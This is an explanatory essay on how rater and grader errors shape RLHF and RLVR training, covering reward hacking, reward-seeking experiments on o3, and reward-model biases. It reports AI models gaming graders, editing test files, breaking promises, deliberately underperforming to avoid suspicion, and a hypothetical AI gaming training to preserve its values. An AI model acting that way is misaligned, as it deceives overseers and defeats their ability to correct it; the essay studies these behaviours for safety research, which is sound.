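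The OpenAI experiments may also have been too easy because people had probably already discussed many of the test questions online, so the large models might have seen correct answers before being trained on flawed labels. To check this, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to supervise newer vision models that had learned from images without any labels. The students recovered 58% and 42% of the gap, so prior exposure to correct labels is not essential. But those students still had useful knowledge about what the images showed. The equivalent for idealised preferences is less clear, since text records what people say they want far more often than what they would want if they knew more.

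Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which eight- or nine-year-old children label data for the strongest available models. Using questions that adults can answer reliably would let researchers see which of the children's mistakes the models copied.

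## What changes when the model writes the answers that are rated?

With a fixed set of labels, a rater mistake that affects 2% of comparisons stays at 2% however long training lasts. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes the answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more common, so a mistake that is rare at the start can come to affect most comparisons. The assistant also gets feedback on its own behaviour across many tasks, so it could learn about the grader.

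### How selection concentrates mistakes

Suppose an assistant answers the same tax question many times, and 2% of its answers are wrong but so persuasive that they score above every honest one. The simplest way to use a grader is best-of-n sampling, in which the developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner is misleading whenever at least one of the n candidates is, which happens with probability

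$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

| Share of candidates that mislead | One answer | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 | Best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 8% | 28% | 73% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% | 23% |

The grader makes the same mistake in every column, and only the number of answers it chooses from changes. Even if only 0.1% of answers were misleading, choosing from 4,096 candidates, as Sharma and colleagues did to produce their persuasive falsehoods, would turn up a misleading answer 98% of the time. This is an extreme case, because some honest answers may score higher than the misleading ones, and a large enough n favours whichever kind of answer gets the very highest scores.

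Reinforcement learning has a similar effect on the assistant itself. Developers usually penalise it for drifting from its starting behaviour, and a number β sets the penalty's strength. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In the invented tax example, raters chose the wrong answer 80% of the time, which gives it a score advantage of 1.39. If 2% of the assistant's starting answers have this advantage and all the others score the same, the share of wrong answers grows to 8% when β is 1, 25% when β is 0.5 and 84% when β is 0.25.

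Random errors do less damage than systematic ones. If a person scores each answer afresh, a careless rating may give a bad answer a high score once, but similar answers will score lower on average after that. A reward model, however, gives the same answer the same score every time. Some of its faults may come from random errors in its training labels, but it repeats them consistently, so the assistant can learn to exploit them.

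Developers can look for these faults by asking raters to compare the assistant's latest answers, then retrain the reward model on the new labels. Raters will mark down answers that scored well only because of a quirk in the reward model, but not answers that fool them. As the assistant writes more answers that fool raters, more of them enter the dataset. In the tax example, the intended function's head start of 1,000 bits lasted for about 42,000 comparisons. If best-of-16 sampling raises the share of tax questions from 2% to 28%, it lasts for only about 3,000. Christiano's optimism about labelling errors was about a small number of bad labels, and selection can make them much more common.

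*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to predict how behaviours change during reinforcement learning, using ideas from population genetics. Its researchers found that a behaviour's frequency beforehand was informative, but that the frequency could change dramatically. Predictions improved when they also used the behaviour's advantage under the reward function. For the reward itself they used the equation

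$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. They estimated the constant from one run, and the resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

The equation implies that misleading answers increase slowly at first. If they earn one point more than all the others, the spread of scores is 0.14 when they make up 2% of attempts and 0.5 when they make up half. Once nearly every answer is misleading, the spread shrinks again, and so does the pressure to change.

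### Have models learned to mislead their graders?

The best-known experiment with people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. They trained language models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems.

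Researchers who later reviewed the study's code reported bugs that had made the training setup unrealistic. When they fixed and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. Rewarding high ratings still creates pressure to mislead whenever persuasive wrong answers score highest, but this study is now weak evidence of how strongly that pressure affects real models.

Automated graders provide a cleaner example. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* examines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program, rather than a person or a reward model, checks the answer. The models had to find a rule behind a set of examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The program tested only whether the output gave the right result for each example. Models trained this way stopped looking for rules and listed the answer for each train separately, which passed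 the check. The paper attributes this to the flawed check, not to a failure to understand the task.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

The models in the train example took an unintended action that scored well, which is what reward hacking usually means. This doesn't show whether they had reasoned about the checking program. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which requires the model to act on such reasoning, and either can occur without the other.

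| | Behaves as intended | Takes unintended actions that score well |
|---|---|---|
| Does not reason about reward | Solves a coding task | A boat in a racing game goes round in circles collecting points |
| Reasons about reward | Solves the task properly because graders would probably catch a cheat | Writes code that passes the tests without solving the task, expecting a higher reward |

The bottom-left case is hard to notice because the behaviour is good. Reward-seeking also differs from copying raters' mistakes out of habit. An assistant that habitually writes long answers because they have scored well will keep writing them after raters come to prefer short ones, while a reward-seeker that learns of the change should switch.

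### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI built an experiment on this difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They changed what a model believed about its grader, then checked whether its behaviour changed too.

In the basic version, they had a language model write thousands of documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, about a fictional world. In that world, the grader might prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy learned from about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about the other party. The documents never showed an AI following anyone's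 preference, because the model might then have simply imitated that AI. If both copies then wrote code in the style that their own documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preference over the other party's.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but the model might have disbelieved it or treated it as a test. In one of their examples, a model recognised a stated grader preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead.

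Giving two parties opposing preferences also stopped models from inferring one party's preference from the other's. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured list comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and began using them. Likewise, a model whose only goal was to help users might copy the grader's style on the assumption that users liked it too.

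To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its role poorly.

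They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's o3 model from a single reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Preferences among those other three parties changed much less, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to every new belief. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

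Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. One copy of each model learned that the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model needed administrator rights to finish a programming job. To get them, it had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but the job required that tool.

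| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke promises before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break them. They made it keep most of its promises when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the task completed. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level, perhaps because reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. Comparing the two copies is therefore more informative than looking at either rate alone. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap between the copies for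 the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

Some of the model's written reasoning referred explicitly to the grader. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treated deception as a failure, then wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?" It made the promise and broke it. But written reasoning would have been a poor measure of the change, because both checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts on a separate set of tests designed to bring out such reasoning.

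The method also picked out two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style on short Python tasks was 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents had not mentioned test files, so the gpt-oss model had probably learned something broader than how to edit them.

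The evidence for an increase during ordinary training still comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on thousands of documents might also change more than the intended belief. The researchers considered several other explanations for the increase, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better or think for longer, and found none adequate.

It is also unclear how much of this survives later training. In a discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, participants consider whether later training removes o3's reasoning about reward or only masks it. One participant with access to evidence about the model concluded that it was "definitely not completely undone".

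### No such effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment during a course on AI safety research. It used Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The attempt did not reproduce the effect.

This counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning with an automated grader produces a detectable reward-seeker. It is weaker evidence about o3, because the two setups differed. Højmark and colleagues compared four checkpoints from one training run at a leading AI company, and that run was probably much larger than Olmo's. Their checkpoints had no safety training, whereas Olmo's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model goes through preference training before RLVR. They also updated all of o3's weights when they trained it on the documents, while the files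 vigji released include adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original network unchanged.

Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that their documents didn't work well. They needed many rounds of adjustment before the documents reliably affected behaviour. Kimi K2.5 is a reason to take this warning seriously, since it had learned to edit its own test files and still moved by only 15 points.

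Reinforcement learning affects how Olmo models respond to being tested. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model that differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. The version with more training mentioned that it might be under evaluation about twice as often. Preference training had earlier made such remarks much rarer. A model can hardly side with the grader without some ability to notice that it is being tested, though noticing a test doesn't mean that it sides with the grader.

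A smaller Olmo model, with 7 billion parameters, also learned to hack its rewards during reinforcement learning in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and it sometimes behaved badly on other tests. So the null result probably does not mean that Olmo models are immune. The RLVR that Olmo 3 received may have been too short, too uniform or too hard to cheat on, and a longer series of checkpoints would help to distinguish these explanations.

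### Does reward become the goal?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to the idea of reward-seeking in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the model doesn't need to want reward or even have a concept of it for this to happen. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats one of Turner's examples, a machine with a routine that grabs trash whenever its trash detector fires near the centre of its view. If picking up trash earns reward, training will strengthen this routine, and the machine can keep collecting reward indefinitely without thinking about reward.

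The objection is right that reward does not automatically become the model's goal. But reward strengthens computations that tend to accompany high scores, and these can include thinking about the grader. Which one comes to control the model's answers depends on how these computations compete during training, and researchers have begun to describe this competition mathematically.

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives the simplest account. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and thinks about the grader in 10 of them. Those 10 earn an average reward of 0.7 and the rest earn 0.5. If training makes each attempt more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share that involves thinking about the grader changes by

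$$\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{trait},\text{reward})}{\text{average reward}}=\frac{0.1\times0.9\times0.2}{0.52}\approx0.035$$

and so rises from 10% to about 13.5%. The full equation has another term for changes in the trait itself. The covariance is the same whether the trait caused the higher reward or only happened to accompany it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this equation on a language model learning to solve school maths problems. The researchers tracked features of the model's internal activity while rewarding it only for correct answers. They fixed the part of the network that computed these features, so the features could become more common only if the model changed which answers it wrote. The equation described the changes accurately. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, but less strongly with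 how much it changed. This supports Turner's description of what reward does, and shows that reward can strengthen traits nobody was rewarding.

The Price equation describes one step at a time. *Physics of RL* uses its toy model to ask what happens over a whole training run, when both ways of thinking also improve with practice. The model resembles another equation from biology, the replicator equation, which in its basic form is

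$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)(a-b)$$

Here p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, a is the average reward of those attempts, and b is the average reward of the others. If a stayed above b, reward-seeking would eventually become the dominant approach. But practice raises both a and b, and the model gets more practice at whichever approach it uses more.

Suppose the model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts, and succeeds in 80% of those and 20% of the rest. For simplicity, assume the 80% stays fixed while the log-odds of success in ordinary attempts rise by about 1 per unit of time. The share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward then grows to only about 2% before ordinary attempts succeed as often, and declines afterwards. This is Turner's case, in which the model learns a good routine and reasoning about reward no longer helps. If the log-odds for ordinary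 attempts rise a tenth as fast, the share reaches about 98% before ordinary attempts catch up.

Varied training can change the outcome because learning transfers between tasks. Suppose the fast-learning case had 100 more tasks like it, and whatever strengthened the habit of reasoning about reward on one task also strengthened it a tenth as much on each of the others, while ordinary skills did not transfer. The habit would grow 11 times as fast on every task and reach about 99% before ordinary skill caught up. The same thing can happen if skill at pleasing graders transfers better than ordinary skills do, even if reasoning about reward gives no advantage at the start.

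These assumptions favour reward-seeking. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that reward-seeking might depend on ordinary skill in each task, since a model that can't do the work gains little from knowing what a grader rewards. Reasoning about reward also takes computation, which the toy model leaves out. Habits tied to a particular kind of task might also lead the model to better strategies there than general thoughts about reward would.

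The same reader noted that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Working out what the user wants transfers too. Variety should favour both that strategy and reward-seeking over narrow habits. The two earn the same reward where the grader is right, but reward-seeking earns more where the grader makes predictable mistakes. So variety makes the model more likely to learn a general strategy, and the grader's errors influence which one it learns.

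Trait Selection Decomposition, a December 2026 framework from Apollo Research and its collaborators, measures training pressures without assuming these competing speeds in advance. The researchers checked it against several kinds of reinforcement learning. Like the toy model, it predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work in many environments. Researchers could use it to test whether thinking about graders increased in a run like o3's because it earned more reward on the tasks where it occurred, or because it spread from other tasks.

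Turner's objection is therefore a sound warning against assuming that reward-seeking must appear, and the Olmo result fits it. The o3 results show that something like reward-seeking can appear, at least on coding tasks, but not that o3 wanted reward above everything else. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* makes the same point. The commenter doubts that o3 would have tampered with its own reward mechanism given the chance, and thinks it wanted to "solve the task" only in certain coding contexts. They also predict that stronger training could still push models part of the way towards pursuing whatever helps them succeed in training.

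Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that would do equally well in training, with no special reason to expect it over the others. It also says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because techniques such as inoculation prompting may let intended motivations score nearly as well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the unintended things that current models do to score well as "still somewhat incoherent", which is hard to reconcile with a single settled goal. OpenAI notes that a model might seek approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The belief experiment can't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake.

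### From automated graders to human raters

The calculation about selection applies equally to human raters and grading programs, because it depends only on which answers get the highest scores. The evidence about reward-seeking is harder to apply to human raters. In the o3 study, the grader was a program that scored code, and the late checkpoint followed it over human users. That is worrying, but it does not show that a model would follow human raters over a better standard.

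A program can score millions of attempts by the same rule. Human raters see far fewer answers, disagree with one another, and usually influence the assistant through a reward model. An assistant that learned to aim for high scores in such training might therefore learn the reward model's quirks before it learned anything about people. Coding tasks also contain visible signs of how the grader works, such as test files, which is partly why Højmark and colleagues chose them. They suggest that a chatbot trained on human preferences may be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, but they did not test this.

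*Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) suggests that models may treat automated and human graders differently. They would follow automated graders to the letter, without thinking much about the purpose of the task. This behaviour would carry over only partly to work that people will judge, where models would still make more effort to infer what is wanted. Puria worries that attempts to remove models' general knowledge of automated graders could weaken this separation and make models behave worse on work that people judge. Puria does not consider this scenario the most likely outcome.

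On the other hand, human raters may be easier to model than scoring programs, because models have already had practice at predicting people, as Burns and colleagues warned. The features that mislead raters, such as a confident tone or irrelevant citations, appear in the text of the answers, so an assistant could discover their effect by trial and error even if it never thought about raters.

Researchers could run the belief experiment with human raters. They could train one copy of a chatbot on documents saying that raters prefer confident answers and users prefer cautious ones, train another on documents saying the reverse, and compare checkpoints of both from before and after RLHF. If RLHF only taught the chatbot to sound confident, the two copies would differ little. If the gap between them grew, with each copy favouring the style its documents attribute to raters, that would be the first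 good evidence that training on human judgements teaches a model to aim at those judgements.

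## Can the intended function still win, and if not, what replaces it?

Predictable errors make a model less likely to learn the intended function, but they don't determine what it learns instead. It might learn the rater function or a target-plus-error rule, which is the intended function with a few simple mistakes added. The two can agree on nearly all the training labels and still behave very differently on a new case.

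### One forged citation

Suppose an assistant supports a medical claim by citing a journal article that doesn't exist, and the raters would not look the article up. An honest answer would make the same claim cautiously and admit to having no source. In the table, a function accepts the forged answer if it scores that answer above the honest one, and the error rule is "prefer confident answers".

| Answer with the forged citation | Intended function | Target plus error rule | Rater function |
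|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious tone | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Confident tone | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Confident tone, but the article carries the date 2035 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

In the last row the raters would notice the forgery, so the rater function gets it right and the crude rule gets it wrong.

Real raters behave enough like this to make the example realistic. The Search Arena users studied by Miroyan and colleagues rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Links to technology sites and community blogs also slightly raised an answer's chance of winning, while links to Wikipedia lowered it. A rater function that fit these votes would score a forged link to a programming forum above a forged link to Wikipedia. The rule "prefer confident answers" doesn't include that preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists invented supporting details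 among the known biases of reward models.

The functions also reward different behaviour in an assistant. Suppose the target plus error rule subtracts 2 points for a forged citation and adds 3 for a confident tone. A confident forgery then scores 1, which beats a cautious honest answer at 0, but a confident answer with a real source scores at least 3. An assistant trained on these scores would sound too sure of itself, yet it would still do better by finding real sources. Under the rater function, a forged source scores as well as a real one if nobody checks. It may even score higher, because an invented article can support the claim more neatly than any real one.

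### Why the difference matters for safety

Developers can detect a crude rule fairly easily, because it fails on easy questions as well as hard ones. They can take a question with a known answer, write the wrong answer confidently and the right one hesitantly, and compare the scores. The rater function passes this test whenever raters know the answer. It is wrong only where raters are wrong, so the same raters would see little wrong with its choices. These errors fall on the questions where people most need help.

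Højmark and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with assistants that act on beliefs about their grader. Such an assistant may do well on safety tests because it aims at whatever the testers reward. If developers penalise a bad behaviour, the assistant may learn only that this grader penalises it. Developers usually correct a model that has learned the wrong rule by adding training cases where that rule gives the wrong answer. This may not work on a reward-seeking assistant, because if it predicts the grader correctly, it gets full reward on the added cases too.

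Anthropic's published safety report on Claude Mythos describes a model that got hold of the correct answers without authorisation, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A simple preference for confident answers could not produce that behaviour, because it required some idea of what a checker would notice.

A crude rule can still do harm, because heavy selection favours the answers that get the largest bonus for confidence, and some of those will be dangerous. There is also no sharp boundary between the two outcomes, since a function with enough added rules would match the raters on nearly every case.

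### What reward models seem to learn

The best test would use cases where raters and a crude rule disagree. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* comes fairly close. It used a language model to rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, such as length or vagueness, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. It made 100 pairs for each of five features and took the majority view of three people on each pair. It then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset.

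The reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The exaggerated features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. An accurate model of raters should have matched people's choices more closely, so the result suggests that the reward models learned crude rules.

The 39.4% figure warrants some caution, though, because a vote of three people is noisy. On flattery and length, the three people agreed with one another about as often as expected by chance, so even a function that modelled raters' tendencies perfectly would have conflicted with the majority on close to half of those pairs.

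Vagueness is more informative because people largely agreed about it. If each person picks the more popular answer with probability $p$, the average agreement among three people is $1-p(1-p)$. The observed 86% corresponds to $p\approx0.83$, assuming every pair was equally clear. A majority of three would then pick the more popular answer about 92% of the time. A function that knew which answer was more popular would therefore conflict with the majority on about 8% of pairs, whereas the reward models conflicted with the majority on more than half.

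The people who judged these pairs had not labelled the training data, so the models might have learned a preference that the original labellers held and the new judges didn't. But in a sample of 2,500 training pairs, vagueness had about the same correlation with the chosen answer as in the new judgements. The models' preference for vague answers therefore seems to be their own error rather than one copied from raters, and the argument about predictable rater errors neither predicts nor explains it.

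Results on list formatting look different. When only one answer in a training pair had a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of tests. This gap need not mean that the models exaggerated the preference, because a function that correctly predicts a 65.5% preference will score the answer with the list higher every time. The models also matched the new judges closely on this feature, so either a rule that favours lists or a good model of raters would explain the result.

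### Confidence, agreement and length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested a rule very close to the one in the citation example. They presented the same answer to five reward models either directly ("The answer is…") or after an admission of uncertainty. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it followed the admission. When the right answer followed the admission, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

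Raters may share this preference, so the test alone can't distinguish a crude rule from the rater function. The researchers got clearer evidence by identifying a single direction in each network's internal activity that corresponded to hedging, and removing it. The bias shrank in every model, while average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. This makes the bias look like a separate rule added to an otherwise useful function.

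Agreement with the user could not be removed this cleanly. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly without help, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. Removing one direction could not reduce this harmful agreement without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The bias may be part of how these models judge answers in general. That would fit the rater function better than a single added rule would, though it doesn't prove that the models represent raters.

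Evidence on length also suggests that reward models learn crude rules. On school maths questions, an older reward model favoured long answers, but several newer ones penalised them and more often scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. The developers of the newer models had selected training data to remove a bias towards length, and seem to have overcorrected. There is no sign that raters would choose these wrong answers because they were short.

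Another test, in *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), used comparisons in which voters' choices went against style, for example by favouring the shorter answer. Five reward models agreed with the voters only 20% to 51% of the time. These figures make the models look worse than they are, because the researchers selected the pairs by how people voted. Suppose voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time and nothing in the text predicts the exceptions. A perfect rater function would score the longer answer higher every time, and would get all the selected exceptions wrong.

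Language models used as judges also weigh citations differently from people. Hou and colleagues had four models judge the same pairs of scientific answers that the SciArena researchers had judged. A one-standard-deviation lead in the diversity of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points with the models and by 1.8 points with the researchers. A similar lead in the number of citations lowered that chance by 12.8 points with the only judge trained as a reward model and by 3.5 points with the researchers. The models could not open the sources and may have had little training on labels from experts like these. Still, their preferences look more like rough versions of the experts' tastes than an accurate model of them.

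In a smaller dataset, experts with doctorates marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list. A rater function for those experts would reject a forged citation that did not match the list, but could accept one with a matching entry.

The tests suggest that current reward models mostly combine a useful estimate of quality with crude rules, some of which raters don't use. But most of these models are small, and they only score answers. A capable assistant might learn something closer to a model of its grader.

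### Exploiting a bias without practice

An assistant that has learned separate rules should exploit only the mistakes that training rewarded it for exploiting. One that aims at high scores should also exploit a new mistake as soon as it learns about it. Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model with this aim in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught it about errors in the reward models used for RLHF, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors that it knew about but had not been trained to exploit.

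This shows that a language model can apply a general aim of pleasing reward models to new cases, but the researchers set out to create that aim, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. They also told the model what the errors were, whereas an ordinary assistant would have to work them out from its rewards or from what it had read. And the errors were those of reward models, whose errors may be easier to describe than people's.

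The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues removes part of the first limit, because the model often acted on its new beliefs about the grader without being trained to. In the citation example, such an assistant might forge a reference in an unfamiliar field just because it had read that raters there never check. The rule "prefer confident answers" would not lead it to do that.

### Is the intended function simpler, or already learned?

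Optimists hope that the rule behind good answers will be simple for a model that has already learned from a lot of text. That text teaches, for example, that scholars shouldn't invent references, so further training might only have to get the model to use that knowledge. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez et al., 2025) argues that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to continue text. If so, the intended function could begin with a large advantage.

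Christiano replies that the model can reuse its ability to predict people, while honest answering may need new rules for translation. Prior learning therefore helps both functions, and the question is which one needs less additional learning.

The case for predicting people is even stronger when they write the training answers themselves. A true answer can be worded in many ways, and a model has to predict which wording the person chose even if nobody makes mistakes. Preference labels contain much less information about how a person would word an answer, because the rater only picks between two existing answers.

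The need for translation probably matters less for today's chatbots than in Christiano's examples. A model that learned from human text already represents much of what it knows in terms that people use. It also can't work out from its general knowledge of people which mistakes a particular group of raters will make when they have three minutes and no internet access, so it would have to learn that from the labels. The balance could change for a system like the one guarding the diamond, whose predictions might depend on concepts that people have no words for.

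A bias towards simplicity might also favour neither function. Cruz, Pona and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, suggest that models may rely on features that are easy to extract from what they have already learned, and generalise less well as a result. A model can recognise a confident tone from a few words, whereas checking a citation takes knowledge of the literature, and predicting whether a rater would believe it takes knowledge of both the subject and the rater. Tone is by far the easiest of the three to use, which fits what Fein and colleagues found.

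Which function is easier to learn may change as models improve, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes in the OpenAI experiments. But predicting the rater can also be easier for a larger model, so greater ability doesn't clearly favour the intended function.

### Wentworth's window

In 2020, Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* described a way in which bad labels might help. Many image networks contain something simple, such as the activity of one neuron, that responds to trees, even though nobody designed them to. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises what matters about a thing for predicting other things far away, so many different learning systems will find it useful. He thought human values might also be a natural abstraction, and gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would develop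 a simple internal representation of them.

Developers would then train such a network on an imperfect record of what people want. If the record is very noisy, the network may never learn the details of how people produced it. The best available way to predict the labels might be to use its existing concept of human values as a stand-in for the flawed measure of them.

For this to work, the labels have to be good enough to single out human values, but too poor to reveal the rating process. Wentworth warned that this range might not exist. He gave this path a 10–20% chance of success if the network has a simple representation of human values. His overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

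The tax example gives a rough size for the window. Suppose the learner needs 200 bits of evidence to favour the concept of a good answer over guessing. If raters are right 80% of the time on ordinary questions, that takes about 800 comparisons. With the 1,000-bit head start used earlier, the rater function overtakes the intended function only after about 42,000 comparisons, so the window lies between those two numbers.

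If the labels are noisier, so that raters choose the better answer on only 60% of ordinary questions and the worse answer on 60% of tax questions, singling out the concept takes about 7,500 comparisons, and the rater function overtakes it after about 430,000. Both numbers are roughly ten times larger than with the less noisy labels. Noise therefore protects the intended function only if the developer stops collecting labels before the rater function overtakes it. The window between the two points is wide because predictable mistakes are rare or mild compared with the information the labels give about good answers.

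With a short error rule, the intended function can stop winning much earlier, after only 2,500 comparisons in the original tax example. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested may have passed this point for confidence while still far from a full model of raters.

Wentworth doubted that the window was wide. He expected most training objectives to be so far from what people value that a little data would expose the difference. Trying many objectives and keeping the systems that seemed to work would select for systems that look right to developers, so the same problem would recur in the choice of objective.

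In a further objection, one reader of the essay argued that a network that predicts people well would have a concept of human values, but also concepts of what people say about values, probably several for different groups. Labels come from what people say, so those concepts would fit the labels better, and the more such concepts there are, the more likely it is that one of them fits best. Wentworth agreed and said this was why he expected the path to fail.

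The objection is strong if the network already has a good concept of what these raters would say. The evidence on vagueness suggests that some reward models lack this concept, or at least don't use it. But these models matched neither the raters' view nor the intended one, so a model that departs from the raters' view doesn't necessarily match the intended one.

### Do early lessons last?

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre hoped that simple early lessons, such as that injuring people is bad, might still shape an AI's motives once it could predict its raters well.

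Tyre saw that this requires the AI to generalise by the right amount. If it generalises too little, it may learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but not learn that the same applies to birch-handled ones. If it generalises too much, it will treat every lesson as evidence of what raters reward, and aim for that.

Wentworth replied that people keep many crude instincts because humans are only just intelligent enough to have built a technological civilisation. An AI might go on training long after it could reason about its own training, so less of its behaviour would come from early habits. Whenever a habit conflicted with getting high ratings, training would favour the behaviour that got them. Wentworth allowed that AIs might keep more of their early habits if their abilities increase sharply after training, perhaps because someone finds a better way to prompt them.

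Tyre suggested another way for early values to survive. An AI that understood its training might want to protect the values it had, and could do so by predicting which behaviour the raters would mistakenly reward and producing it. Training would then do little to change it. Tyre called this scenario bizarre. It would not reassure developers much, because during training such an AI would look just like one that cared about ratings.

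Some evidence from language models supports each side. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks the values that models express at different stages of training. Models acquired most of these values from example answers, before any preference training. Later training on widely used preference datasets changed them very little, because the chosen and rejected answers expressed similar values. But preference training could override the earlier values when the researchers used artificial datasets in which the two answers expressed very different values.

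In one case of Geodesic's toy model of rich-get-richer effects, an AI can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, while cheating always earns full reward. If cheating is rare at the start, the AI learns the honest strategy first, but with enough further training it switches to cheating.

The delay can be very long. If the AI only ever cheats or tries honestly, the model's update rule implies that the share of attempts that cheat, $h$, changes at the rate

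$$\frac{dh}{dt}=2\delta\,h^2(1-h)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the extra reward for cheating, here 0.2. Growth is slow when $h$ is small because a rare strategy gets few updates.

| Share of attempts that cheat at the start | Training time until half of them cheat, if cheating earns 0.2 more | If it earns 0.02 more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 units | 330 |
| 1% | 270 | 2,700 |
| 0.1% | 2,530 | 25,300 |

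In reinforcement learning, making cheating ten times rarer at the start delays it by a factor of eight or nine. In the Bayesian version of the tax example, the rater function would need only about 3.3 more bits of evidence, or 140 more comparisons, to overcome a prior ten times smaller. Early training that makes cheating rarer can therefore matter much more in reinforcement learning than the Bayesian calculation suggests, especially if raters' mistakes give cheating only a small advantage.

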